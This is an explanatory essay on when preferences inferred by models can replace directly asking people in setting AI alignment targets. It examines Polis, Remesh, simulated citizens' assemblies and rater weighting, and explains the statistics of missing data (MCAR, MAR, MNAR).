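# When Can Inferred Preferences Replace Asking People in Setting AI Alignment Targets?

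## Alignment targets, and two ways of learning what people want

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to behave as people want them to. For the language models behind chatbots, developers do much of this work in a late stage of training that rewards some responses over others. An *alignment target* is the standard for those rewards, made up of the values, principles or preference data that developers train a system to follow. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, define the term more narrowly, as a data structure that developers can turn into an objective function, which is a score that training is designed to raise. Under this definition, a collection of opinions is not an alignment target until someone puts it into a form that training can use.

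One common form of alignment target is a large set of comparisons. Paid raters mark the better response in each pair, and the system learns to produce responses like the ones they marked. Another form is a written list of principles, which developers call a constitution. Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) point out in *Living constitutions* that comparisons leave the values behind them unstated, while people can read, cite and dispute a document.

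Neither form specifies whose wishes to include, or which kind. The philosopher Iason Gabriel asked in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) whether an AI system should do what a person intends or what is good for that person. The two differ when the person lacks information or reasons badly. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) separates the normative problem of choosing a target from the epistemic problem of finding out what people want. A developer who answers the normative problem democratically, by deciding that the system should follow the values of the public that will live with it, still has to find out what that public thinks.

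### From an opinion to training data

In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on public participation in technology, asked American adults to help write rules for a chatbot. They used Polis, an online platform where people submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,002 people contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After moderation, 275 statements remained.

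To decide which contributed statements to keep, the team sorted voters into two opinion groups by their voting patterns, estimated the share of each group that agreed with a statement, and multiplied the two shares. The cut-off was 0.723, so a statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other (a product of 0.72) would just have missed it. The team then reworded the statements it kept as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". According to *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's own account of the project, a grader model next compared two possible responses to each prompt and picked the one more consistent with a principle. These picks became the training data. Anthropic has since widened the method. According to its 2026 announcement, *Claude’s new constitution*, Claude itself uses the document to write example conversations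 and rank responses, all of which can be used to train later models.

Votes therefore influence the model through an estimated share. An error of one or two percentage points in that share can decide whether a principle near the cut-off enters the constitution.

### Asking and inferring

*Direct consultation* means getting people's own answers through surveys, votes, interviews or deliberation. An *inferred preference* is an opinion that a model assigns to a person or group who did not state it. The Polis votes were direct consultation, but nobody voted on every statement. Such votes are recorded in a *vote matrix*, a table with one row per participant and one column per statement, in which most cells are empty.

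Huang and colleagues give the average as 34 votes per person, though their totals imply 38. Even at 38, and even if every vote had gone to one of the 275 statements that survived moderation, voters would have filled only about 14% of the table. The filled fraction is votes per person divided by the number of statements, and people won't vote more just because there are more statements. If ten thousand participants wrote statements at the same rate, they would produce about 11,000 before moderation, and 40 votes each would fill less than 0.4% of the cells. Voting on all 1,127 original statements, at ten seconds each, would have taken each person more than three hours.

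Asking people also takes money and time. Kristina Gligorić, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, says a four-week survey costs $20,000. Polling has become far more expensive because fewer people respond to surveys, according to the University of Michigan Alumni Association's *AI Is Replacing Humans in Responding to Some Surveys* (2026). In a Google DeepMind study, *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) describe further obstacles specific to AI policy: people cannot join every discussion that concerns them, they would need training before discussing some topics, and some choices depend on information that companies and governments cannot readily share.

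Marlar and Ritter explain in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses* that Gallup is testing simulated answers in partnership with an AI company called Simile. Pew Research Center's *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling’s future?* notes that some companies already ask AI what people would think instead of asking people.

### Three tasks that share a name

People use "predicting opinions" to mean at least three different tasks, which we can distinguish with some notation. Let $Y_{ij}$ be 1 if person $i$ agrees with statement $j$ and 0 otherwise. Let $R_{ij}$ be 1 if the developer observed $Y_{ij}$ and 0 if not. Let $X_i$ be the traits the developer knows about person $i$, such as age, region or party. We omit the subscripts when discussing a single statement.

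*Filling gaps.* Here the person took part and answered some statements, so $R_{ij}=1$ for some $j$ and 0 for the rest. The model has that person's other answers to go on, which are usually better clues than demographics. Statisticians call the filling of such gaps imputation. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, describe how Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, does it. With notes in place of statements, the system predicts person $i$'s rating of note $j$ as

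$$\hat{Y}_{ij} = c + g_i + h_j + s_i t_j$$

Here $g_i$ is how generous the person is with ratings, $h_j$ is how highly people in general rate the note, and $s_i$ and $t_j$ are the positions of the person and the note on a scale of viewpoints that the algorithm learns from the votes; $c$ is the same for everybody. When the person and the note are on the same side of the scale, the last term is positive and raises the predicted rating. The algorithm fits these numbers to the existing ratings and then uses them to predict the missing ones. Remesh, a platform that the United Nations has used in peacebuilding, also infers unseen votes, with a reported accuracy of 75 to 80%. That figure is hard to judge without knowing what share of all votes are "agree", because if 75% are, a program that always guesses "agree" is right 75% of the time.

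When a model stands in for someone who did not take part, $R_{ij}=0$ for every $j$, and the model has only $X_i$ plus whatever it can learn from other people. *Beyond the Mean* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests this using a South Korean survey of 1,466 people about COVID-19 misinformation. The methods it tests had the answers of at most 74 respondents and predicted those of the other 1,392 from their profiles. This was easier than real use in two ways. The profiles included psychological scales and measures of exposure to news, which a developer will rarely have for someone who did not take part. Choi and colleagues also chose the 74 at random, whereas real nonparticipants often have their own reasons for staying away.

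*Simulating a whole public from profiles.* This method does not require a real person $i$. In persona simulation, the developer writes profiles whose traits match census figures, prompts a language model with each one, and records the output as the answer of the person described. Anthis and colleagues did this while building their system, but said they did not intend the personas as forecasts. They ran 1,000 discussions between AI agents representing invented Americans, on how to govern swarms of AI agents. Every discussion ended at the earliest round the rules allowed, because the agents already agreed. Real publics rarely agree so readily, and the team switched to dividing a fixed budget to get any lasting disagreement.

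*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) reports a harder test. It built agents from the survey records of real participants in a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll on two nuclear reactors, then compared them with the real panel at each stage. It found that matching the population's opinions and changing stance through discussion were separate properties, so success at one is weak evidence of success at the other. An agent built from a particular person's earlier answers is called a *digital twin*, and it is based on far more information than an agent built from an invented profile.

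People confuse these tasks because the same language model can do all of them and each produces a completed table. But accuracy measured on filling gaps does not apply to predictions about absent people, let alone invented ones.

Predictions can also be less accurate when a question is entirely new to the model. Kim and Lee (2023), in *AI-Augmented Surveys*, trained a model on the General Social Survey, which has questioned Americans since 1972, and measured how often it ranked a randomly chosen "agree" answer above a randomly chosen "disagree" answer (0.5 is chance). The score was 0.868 for individual missing answers, 0.862 for questions the survey had left out in some years, and 0.701 for questions with no answers in the training data. A new principle that nobody has voted on belongs to this last group, so a developer predicting support for it faces the same difficulty.

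### Four things a developer may want to know

A completed table can serve several purposes, and they make different demands on it.

| Quantity | In symbols | Example of a use |
|---|---|---|
| Approval share of a statement | $p_j$, the average of $Y_{ij}$ over the population | Admitting principles above a fixed level of support |
| Ranking of statements | The order of $p_1, p_2, p_3, \dots$ | Keeping the twenty most popular principles |
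| Gap between groups | Average $Y_{ij}$ where $X_i=a$, minus the average where $X_i=b$ | Finding principles that divide the public |
| One person's view | $Y_{ij}$ itself | Letting an AI agent speak for someone |

A model can be right on some of these measures and wrong on others. If it overstates support for every statement by 15 points in every group, it gets the ranking and the gaps between groups exactly right but every share wrong. If 500 of 1,000 people agree with a statement, and a model wrongly counts 100 supporters as opponents and 100 opponents as supporters, its approval share is exactly right but it misrepresents one person in five. If the misclassified supporters are mostly young and the misclassified opponents mostly old, the model also gets the age gap wrong.

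Real tests show the same thing. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) simulated each of 1,271 people who had answered the 2025 Baltimore Area Survey, using that person's demographic profile and answers to 258 questions. They had the language model GPT-4.1 answer 22 questions that were new for 2026, and registered its predictions before the survey went out, so the model could not have memorised the results. A total of 1,161 residents then answered the 2026 survey.

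The simulation put the questions in roughly the right order by average answer, with a rank correlation of 0.71 (1 means the same order, 0 no relation). It was better at predicting which questions would divide city residents from county residents, and in which direction, with a correlation of 0.88. For conservatives and liberals, the correlation was 0.08. This was partly due to the questions, which were mostly about things like local shops and open windows. Conservatives and liberals differed so little on them that the differences in one random half of the real respondents correlated at only 0.35 with those in the other half.

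Individual averages could be far from the real figures even though the ranking was good. The simulated residents' answers put the share who had opened a window in the past day at 64%, but the real figure was 37.5%. That question is about behaviour, but the same error in estimating support for a proposed principle would make a minority position look like a majority one.

Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* describes the opposite pattern, in which the overall estimate is tolerable but the detail is poor. Its simulation missed overall approval of President Trump by about four points, but errors for small subgroups reached 30 points, and the model predicted approval for about 20% of the people who actually disapproved. Verasight is a polling firm with an interest in the answer, so its choice of examples deserves some caution.

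The best method can also depend on the quantity being predicted, so a claim that a model is accurate needs to specify which quantity. Choi and colleagues scored each respondent by how much more credible they found true claims than false ones. Prompting a model with a profile and one claim at a time tracked individual scores better (a correlation of 0.31) than prompting it with five example respondents and all the claims at once (0.18). But the second approach came about twice as close to the real distribution of scores in the population. *RADIUS* (2026), a set of tests for survey simulators, accordingly grades ranking and distribution separately.

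### Whether the inference is right, and whether it has standing

Two questions decide if a developer may infer instead of asking. One is whether the inference is right, meaning whether the model's answers match what people would have said. For a single statement, the approval share splits into a part the developer can see and a part the developer cannot:

$$P(Y=1) = P(Y=1 \mid R=1)\,P(R=1) + P(Y=1 \mid R=0)\,P(R=0)$$

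Consultation measures how many people answered and the share of them with $Y=1$, $P(Y=1 \mid R=1)$, but not the share among people who did not answer, $P(Y=1 \mid R=0)$. A model estimates that second share from $X$ and the answers of those who responded. How far the estimate can be trusted depends on why the others did not answer.

The other question is whether the inference has standing, meaning whether people have reason to accept a target as theirs when a model supplied their side of it. Perfect accuracy would not obviously settle this. *Habermolt* (2026) observes that people have no way to see, sanction or correct the systems that simulate them. Revel and Pénigaud hold that a public has no single, pre-existing will for an instrument to measure. They would let inferred judgements guide a public's thinking about itself, but not bind anyone.

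Anthis and colleagues had 746 people try three ways of setting an AI safety budget: joining a discussion themselves, sending an AI agent that had interviewed them, and giving an interview to a single AI system that then decided alone. Most preferred to join the discussion themselves. The agents still closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single system and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. However, all the participants had spoken to their agent beforehand, unlike people whose opinions a model infers from their age, postcode and political party.

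## How inferred opinions enter alignment targets

The Collective Constitutional AI project used both actual and inferred votes. A thousand people voted on statements, and those with the broadest support became principles. The software that counted the votes also filled in the ones people had not cast, then used the completed table to sort voters into opinion groups. Other projects rely more heavily on predictions. In the most extreme one, researchers trained a model on the votes of an assembly with no human members.

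### Sorting people with votes they did not cast

The votes filled 3.4% of the vote matrix, counting every contributed statement. Gaps on this scale are normal for Polis. The Computational Democracy Project, which develops the platform, explains in *Sparse Matrix* that many participants never see many of the statements, so the algorithms must handle a mostly empty matrix.

*Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) describes how the program fills in missing votes. The program records "agree" as 1, "disagree" as −1 and "pass" as 0, and drops anyone who voted on fewer than seven statements. If a participant didn't vote on a statement, the program fills the gap with the average of other people's votes on it. For example, if 60 people agreed, 20 disagreed and 20 passed, everyone who missed the statement gets a 0.4. This is a very simple kind of imputation because it doesn't use the person's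 votes on other statements.

The program then places each participant on a two-dimensional map using principal components analysis, a method that finds the directions along which the rows of a table differ most. The method first subtracts each column's average from every entry in that column, which turns all the filled-in votes into zeros. A person who voted on 34 of 275 statements has 241 zeros in their row, which pull that person towards the middle of the map. To counter this, Polis multiplies each person's distance from the centre by $\sqrt{C/C_p}$, where $C$ is the number of statements and $C_p$ is the number that person $p$ voted on. For this voter the factor is about 2.8.

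Small and colleagues also reported a bug in the program, which counted statements that moderators had removed as if the participant had voted on them. This pushes the factor back towards 1. They planned to fix the bug in a later release. If it was still there in 2023, it would have had a large effect on the Anthropic exercise, where moderators removed three-quarters of the statements.

A clustering algorithm then groups people who are close together on the map. It tries two to five groups and keeps the number that separates people most cleanly. In the Anthropic exercise it found two groups, with 708 and 386 members. (These add up to 1,094, which does not match the 1,002 participants that Huang and colleagues report.)

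After this, Polis uses only the votes that people cast. It estimates the share of group $g$ that agrees with statement $c$ as

$$P(g,c) = \frac{1 + A(g,c)}{2 + N(g,c)}$$

where $N(g,c)$ is the number of people in the group who voted on the statement and $A(g,c)$ is the number who agreed. The added 1 and 2 give an estimate of one half when nobody in the group has voted, and pull estimates based on a few votes towards one half. Multiplying the shares of all the groups gives the *group-aware consensus*, which is the score that had to reach 0.723. A statement that four people from each group had voted on, all in favour, would score $(5/6)^2 = 0.69$ and fail. With five from each group it would score $(6/7)^2 = 0.73$ and pass. This matters mostly for statements that arrived late, since the 275 that survived moderation had up to 139 votes each on average.

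The filled-in votes therefore affect the constitution only by moving the border between groups, but that can decide whether a statement becomes a principle. For example, a statement that 88% of voters support scores 0.77 and becomes a principle if both groups support it at 88%. With a different border, the larger group might have two-thirds of the voters and support the statement unanimously, while the smaller group supports it at 64%. Overall support is still 88%, but the score is 0.64 and the statement fails.

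Nobody has reported how much filling the gaps in the votes changed the 2023 constitution. It could have affected which statements were included, because the median statement scored 0.70, just below the cut-off. Huang and colleagues chose that cut-off because it yielded 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing constitution. They published the votes, so anyone could fill the gaps in another way, rerun the clustering and count how many principles change.

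Polis also influences which cells end up empty. It chooses the next statement to show each participant at random, but with odds that depend on a priority score:

$$\text{priority}(c) = \left[P_{\text{agree}}(c)\,\bigl(1-P_{\text{pass}}(c)\bigr)\,\bigl(1+E(c)\bigr)\,\bigl(1+2^{\,3-N(c)/5}\bigr)\right]^2$$

Here $P_{\text{agree}}(c)$ and $P_{\text{pass}}(c)$ are the estimated shares of all voters who agree with statement $c$ and who pass on it, $N(c)$ is its number of votes, and $E(c)$ is how far from the centre of the map the program would place someone who agreed with $c$ and voted on nothing else. The last factor is 9 for a statement with no votes and falls towards 1 as votes come in, so new statements get a large boost. Once that boost fades, the program more often shows statements that people agree with or that help to tell people apart. An unpopular statement therefore collects fewer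 votes, so the gaps in its column are partly a result of what other people thought of it.

### Counting predictions as votes

Remesh counts the predictions towards the level of support itself. In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023) used the platform to write rules for AI assistants as part of OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme. They ran the process three times with members of the American public, on medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts. Each run took about two weeks, involved at least 1,500 people and cost roughly $10,000.

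In the first stage, 250 to 300 people learned about the issue, wrote answers to open questions and voted on a small fraction of each other's answers. A model predicted all the other votes. From the completed table, the software worked out what share of each demographic group agreed with each answer, and scored the answer by the group that liked it least:

$$a_{\min}(s) = \min_{G}\, a(s,G)$$

where $a(s,G)$ is the share of group $G$ that agrees with answer $s$. GPT-4 turned the highest-scoring answers into draft clauses, and the organisers chose which to keep. Experts revised the draft, and another 250 to 300 people commented on it. Finally, 1,000 people voted on each clause and on the policy as a whole. Support was 75% for the medical rules, 78% for the vaccine rules and 81% for the rules on wars, and it was at least 70% in every demographic group.

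Predicted votes replace cast votes in the first stage, when the software calculates $a(s,G)$. Polis would have used only cast votes, but on Remesh most of the votes behind a group's share can be predictions.

The model that makes them is called STUMP. Konya, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Elicitation Inference Optimization for Multi-Principal-Agent Alignment*, built it by joining a language model to a latent factor model, which is the kind that Community Notes uses. Community Notes learns a note's position on its scale of viewpoints from the ratings the note receives, so it cannot place a note that nobody has rated. A language model can help because it can turn a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The simplest model that joins the two has the form

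$$P(Y_{ij}=1) = \sigma\left(c + g_i + \mathbf{u}_i \cdot \mathbf{e}_j\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{e}_j$ is the embedding of statement $j$, $\mathbf{u}_i$ is a list of the same length that the program learns from person $i$'s votes, $g_i$ is how readily that person agrees with statements in general, $c$ is the same for everybody, and $\sigma$ converts a number into a probability. If person $i$ agrees with "The AI should cite its sources", $\mathbf{u}_i$ moves towards that statement's embedding. This raises the predicted chance that they will agree with "The AI should say where its facts come from", even if nobody has voted on the second statement.

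STUMP's reported accuracy of 75 to 80% doesn't determine how far off a group's share might be. If 20% of the predictions are wrong, the errors may cancel out, or they may all go in the same direction and shift a share calculated only from predictions by 20 percentage points.

Konya, who works at Remesh, and his co-authors measure success partly by "data efficiency", the number of cells in the table divided by the number of votes people cast. For $N$ people, $K$ statements and $n$ votes, this is $NK/n$. They report that the amount of work each person does stays constant as the consultation grows. If everyone casts $m$ votes, then $n = Nm$ and the efficiency is $K/m$. If everyone also writes one statement, then $K = N$, and doubling the number of participants doubles the efficiency.

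But higher efficiency also means that a smaller share of the table comes from people. With 1,000 participants, 1,000 statements and 20 votes each, the efficiency is 50 and 2% of the cells contain real answers. With 10,000 participants, 10,000 statements and still 20 votes each, the efficiency is 500 and the share falls to 0.2%.

### What a final vote can and cannot catch

In the OpenAI-funded runs, people voted on the finished rules, which guards against one kind of error. If the model wrongly predicts that an answer is popular, the clause based on it will do badly in the final vote. The opposite error is harder to notice, because an answer that the model wrongly predicts to be unpopular never becomes a clause and so never reaches the final vote.

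In *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) address this risk in a similar process, which they ran with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders in 2024. They point out that when statements are scored by the least favourable group, a prediction about a single subgroup, which may be wrong, can exclude a statement. They therefore added a second test, which used the Community Notes model to find statements with high general approval and little slant towards either side. Statements that passed either test went forward, and a language model condensed them into a short list for the participants to vote on. Every statement in the final set had the support of at least 84% of each side.

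If a statement is scored by its lowest estimated support in any group, it is more likely to be wrongly excluded as the number of groups grows. Suppose ten groups each support a statement at 80%, and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 5 points. The lowest of the ten estimates will average about 72%, and it will fall below a 75% threshold about four times in five. Real demographic groups overlap, so their errors are less independent and the problem is smaller, but the bias is always downwards.

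Revel and Pénigaud have a different objection to the rule, which would apply even if every vote were real. Suppose 100 Republicans and 100 Democrats are each unanimous within their party on every issue but one. If one person from each party supports a statement on that issue, it has 1% support in both parties. The rule ranks it above every statement that one party supports unanimously and the other rejects, because the lowest support for those statements in either party is zero.

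Some of the same researchers would like to use this approach on a far larger scale. In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) propose that the most powerful AI systems should follow the "will of humanity", which they represent as a matrix with a row for every human being and a column for every item describing some aspect of possible futures. They take no position on how to combine the rows into a decision. In practice, almost all of the entries would have to be predicted, and billions of rows would contain no answers at all. Filling in those rows is a much harder problem than the one STUMP was built for.

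### Choosing between machine-written drafts

On Polis and Remesh, participants write the statements. In two newer systems, a language model writes them after reading what participants have said in their own words. Both systems, which Revel and Pénigaud describe step by step, use predicted ratings where they would otherwise use votes.

Researchers at Google DeepMind built the first, the Habermas Machine, to help groups find a position they can share. It works like this:

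1. Each participant writes an opinion on the question.
2. A language model writes a set of candidate group statements.
3. A second model predicts how much each participant would like each candidate, and turns the scores into a ranking for each person. It has learned each person's tastes from an earlier exercise, in which they ranked statements on an unrelated issue.
4. The program combines the predicted rankings using the Schulze method, a voting rule based on head-to-head contests, and keeps the top four candidates.
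5. The participants rank those four themselves, and the Schulze method picks a winner.
6. They write revisions of the winner, and the process repeats from step 2.

Prediction is used in steps 3 and 4 to narrow the statements to a shortlist of four, a process the participants do not see. It draws on more information than a demographic profile would give, because every participant has written an opinion and ranked some statements. People then make the final choice from the shortlist. If the model misjudges a minority in the group, the statement that this minority would have strongly supported may not be among the four. Members of the minority can bring the idea back through the revisions in step 6, an option that participants in a single Remesh vote do not have.

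The second system, generative social choice, looks for a set of statements that covers the range of opinion in a group. Suppose 100 people want five statements. Each statement should then represent 20 people, or $n/k$ for $n$ people and $k$ statements. A language model tries to write a statement whose 20th-highest rating is as high as possible, so that at least 20 people rate it at that level or above. The system also uses a language model to predict each person's rating from their survey answers and examples of how they rated other statements. The 20 people with the highest predicted ratings count as satisfied and leave the pool, and the process repeats with the other 80.

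This procedure is mathematically guaranteed to satisfy justified representation, which means that whenever at least $n/k$ people all approve of the same statement, at least one of them approves of something in the final set. The guarantee holds for real people only to the extent that the ratings used match their own. If the model is wrong about five of the first 20, those five leave the pool with a statement they dislike, and no later round tries to write one for them. Participants in the original study also rated the final statements, which can reveal such errors, but only after the set is complete.

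### An assembly with no people in it

All these systems start from something that participants wrote or voted on, but Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used no participants in *Utility Engineering*. They had found that language models have fairly consistent preferences between possible states of the world, including some they considered alarming, and they wanted to replace these with the preferences of a citizens' assembly. They simulated the assembly instead of drawing ordinary people by lot and having them deliberate, as organisers of a real one do.

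They began with 373 possible outcomes, such as a 10% fall in global poverty, a national carbon tax in the United States or the gift of a horse, and made 12,746 questions that each asked for a choice between two of them. For each question they drew six profiles from the US Census Bureau's 2023 American Community Survey. A profile gave a person's age, gender, ethnicity, occupation, household income, marital status and state. To each they added a party, Democrat or Republican, with equal odds. They then gave the profile and the question to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, which chose one of the two outcomes as that person. The result for each question was a vote share:

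$$\hat{p} = \frac{\text{simulated citizens who chose the first outcome}}{6}$$

This share was the alignment target. Mazeika and colleagues used it to train a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with the loss

$$-\hat{p}\,\log P(\text{first}) - (1-\hat{p})\,\log P(\text{second})$$

where $P$ is the probability that the model being trained gives to each answer. If four of the six simulated citizens chose the first outcome, the loss is lowest when the model chooses it with a probability of two-thirds. A second term in the training objective kept the model's internal activations close to their original values, to preserve its general abilities.

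Training raised the small model's agreement with the simulated majority from 73.2% to 90.6% on 2,550 test questions. These questions were not in the training data, so the model had learned something more general than a list of answers. It also showed less political bias after training. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that a citizens' assembly is a promising source of values for this purpose.

The 90.6%, though, measures how well one language model learned to imitate another. Mazeika and colleagues did not ask a sample of Americans the same questions and compare the answers, so the figure does not show whether the simulated majority would match a real one.

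There are also reasons to expect a mismatch. The census profiles have realistic combinations of age, occupation and state, but the researchers assigned party without regard to any of these. The simulated public could therefore have the right number of farmers but the wrong number of Republican farmers, and it contains no independents. The researchers also told the model not to assume that Democrats were far left and, for Republicans, "do not assume moderate ideologies", so their prompt included a decision about what Republicans believe. Each simulated citizen gave a single answer without hearing from the others, so the method is closer to a very small opinion poll than to a deliberative assembly.

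Six votes per question is also very few. If 60% of all possible simulated citizens would choose the first outcome, a random six will produce a majority for the second 18% of the time and a tie 28% of the time. These sampling errors partly average out over ten thousand training questions, but the effects of the prompt and the random party labels do not, because they shift the votes in the same direction every time.

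### Giving more weight to real raters

Most people who compare AI responses for training are self-selected, and they do not resemble the general public. One response is to simulate the missing people. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, instead adjusted how much each real rater counts.

They used PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses and their demographic details. From its raters they formed panels of 145 people that matched American adults on seven traits: ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. The share of a panel in each category, such as married people, had to be within 10% of the national share. Many panels satisfy these quotas. An algorithm also used by organisers of real citizens' assemblies sets up a lottery among these panels. It sets the odds so that the person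 least likely to be picked has the highest possible chance.

Sana and colleagues trained models in two ways. With what they call a Hard Panel, they drew one panel from the lottery and used only its members' ratings. With a Soft Panel, they kept all the raters and weighted each one by $\pi_i$, the probability that the lottery would pick them. The two are closely related. Let $L_i(\theta)$ be the average training loss on rater $i$'s comparisons, for a model with parameters $\theta$. The loss for a panel is the average of $L_i(\theta)$ over its $k$ members, and since rater $i$ is on the panel with probability $\pi_i$, its expected value is

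$$\mathbb{E}\left[L_{\text{panel}}(\theta)\right] = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i} \pi_i\, L_i(\theta)$$

which is the Soft Panel loss. A rater with a 50% chance of selection counts five times as much as a rater with a 10% chance. Averaging over each person's comparisons first means that nobody gains influence by rating more responses.

Sana and colleagues tested the results by comparing the models' behaviour with a 75-clause constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI project. They ranked the models by six methods, and the Hard Panel came first under all of them. The Soft Panel beat training on all raters equally, and the differences grew as model size increased from one billion to eight billion parameters. The Hard Panel's lead over the Soft Panel is odd, because the Soft Panel reproduces the Hard Panel's average and uses more data. The main experiments used a single panel, so the lead may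 be partly due to the particular 145 people on it.

In this method, every preference in the training data comes from a person who expressed it, so developers don't have to rely on a language model to predict what a married Catholic aged 60 would say. But weighting the raters still involves an inference. When developers count one rater five times as much as another, they assume that people who share the first rater's traits but rated nothing would have rated the same way. Sana and colleagues extended this assumption further than most, because their panel included raters from several countries, who stood in for Americans of the same age, religion and education.

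## Why it matters who stays silent

Weighting raters and predicting votes both assume that people who did not answer would have answered like similar people who did. Whether that is true depends on why the answers are missing.

### Three ways for an answer to go missing

Until the 1970s, researchers usually assumed that missing values were missing purely by chance, according to *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018). In *Inference and Missing Data*, Rubin (1976) worked out when an analyst can safely ignore the process that caused values to be missing. Statisticians now sort these processes into three kinds. As before, $Y$ is a person's answer, $R$ is 1 if the developer observed it, and $X$ is the person's known traits.

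An answer is *missing completely at random* (MCAR) if the chance of observing it is the same for everybody:

$$P(R=1 \mid Y, X) = P(R=1)$$

If a server fault deletes a random tenth of the votes on "The AI should cite its sources", the remaining votes are still a fair sample of the originals.

An answer is *missing at random* (MAR) if the chance of observing it may vary with known traits, but does not depend on the answer among people who share those traits:

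$$P(R=1 \mid Y, X) = P(R=1 \mid X)$$

Answers that are "missing at random" can still be missing in a strong pattern. If half of 1,000 participants are under 40, and 80% of the younger half and 40% of the older half support a statement, true support is 60%. But if only 60% of the younger people and 20% of the older people answer, the developer gets 240 yeses from 300 younger people and 40 from 100 older ones, so measured support is 280 out of 400, or 70%. A model that fills the gaps separately for each age group predicts 160 more supporters among the silent younger people and 160 among the silent older people. That makes 600 supporters out of 1,000, which matches the true 60%.

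An answer is *missing not at random* (MNAR), or nonignorable, if $P(R=1 \mid Y, X)$ depends on $Y$ even among people with the same $X$. Answers to an AI company's consultation about AI could easily be MNAR, because people who distrust such companies are less likely to accept the invitation and more likely to reject a statement such as "AI companies should decide which topics a chatbot avoids". If the developer knows only age, region and gender, two people with the same profile can still differ in trust, and the more trusting one is more likely both to answer and to agree.

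The same silence could be MAR for a developer who knew more. If everyone on the invitation list had already answered a question about trust in technology companies, that answer would become part of $X$ and might explain the pattern. In *Synthetic Data for Social Science*, the survey researcher Stephanie Eckman writes that the choice of weighting method matters less than the choice of traits, which should be closely related both to the opinion and to the decision to respond. She sees the same issue in choosing traits for a simulated respondent's prompt.

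### What "ignorable" means

Statisticians call MCAR and MAR gaps *ignorable* in a narrow sense. *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (Seaman, Galati and colleagues, 2013) explains that the process behind the gaps is ignorable if an analyst who models only the opinions reaches the same conclusions as one who models the opinions and the silence together.

A short derivation shows where the condition comes from. Let $\theta$ be the unknown quantities that govern opinions, such as the approval rate in each age group, and $\phi$ those that govern silence, such as response rates. Split the answers into the observed ones, $Y_{\text{obs}}$, and the missing ones, $Y_{\text{mis}}$, and treat the traits as known. The probability of everything the developer sees is then a sum over all the values the missing answers might have had:

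$$P(Y_{\text{obs}}, R) = \sum_{Y_{\text{mis}}} P_\theta(Y_{\text{obs}}, Y_{\text{mis}})\; P_\phi(R \mid Y_{\text{obs}}, Y_{\text{mis}})$$

Under MAR the last factor doesn't depend on $Y_{\text{mis}}$, so it comes out of the sum:

$$P(Y_{\text{obs}}, R) = P_\phi(R \mid Y_{\text{obs}}) \sum_{Y_{\text{mis}}} P_\theta(Y_{\text{obs}}, Y_{\text{mis}})$$

Now $\theta$ appears only in the sum and $\phi$ only in the factor in front of it. That factor is the same for every $\theta$, so an analyst can drop it when looking for the best value of $\theta$. Under MNAR, $\theta$ and $\phi$ do not separate this way, and an analyst who drops the model of who stays silent is maximizing the wrong function.

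Rubin added the condition that $\theta$ and $\phi$ be "distinct", meaning that knowing one puts no limits on the other. If a developer somehow knew that each group's response rate equalled its approval rate, the response rates would be evidence about approval, and ignoring them would waste that evidence.

Ignorable silence can still bias an estimate if the analysis leaves out the traits that explain it. In the example with two age groups, the answers are missing at random (MAR), yet the raw share, which ignores age, is ten points too high. Seaman and colleagues warn that practitioners may take "ignorable" to mean they can forget that data are missing.

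### Gaps the platform makes and gaps people make

Many cells in a vote matrix are empty because the platform never showed the statement to that person. If the platform draws 40 statements at random for each participant, and everyone votes on all 40, the gaps are MCAR. Polis instead chooses statements using a priority score, which makes the gaps depend on opinions. The gaps can still be MAR, because the score uses only recorded votes, and MAR allows gaps to depend on any answer the developer has seen. Seaman and colleagues define MAR for a whole dataset, which covers cases like this one, where one person's gaps depend on other people's answers.

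Platforms have a strong reason to use earlier votes when choosing which statements to show each person. In *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots*, Lindeboom, Grossi and colleagues (2026) studied how many votes a platform needs to pick a short list of statements where as many people as possible approve of at least one. If the platform fixes in advance who votes on what, the number of votes needed for a near-optimal list grows at least with the square of the number of statements. In Polis data, the number of statements grows in proportion to the number of participants, so this is no better than asking everyone about everything. If the platform can adapt to earlier votes, the number needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of statements.

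Adaptive gaps can still distort averages. Suppose a platform shows each new statement to one person, and to a second only if the first agrees. If each statement has the support of half the public, half of the statements end with an average of 0%, a quarter with 50% and a quarter with 100%. The mean of these averages is 37.5% instead of 50%, because statements that the first person rejects get no later votes to offset that. If the developer instead pools the votes on all the statements, half of them are agreements, which is the correct share. The gaps are MAR in both calculations, but Rubin gave a stricter condition, equivalent to MCAR, for judging an estimate by how it behaves over repeated samples. On Polis the distortion is probably small, because new statements get a large boost and most collect far more than one or two votes.

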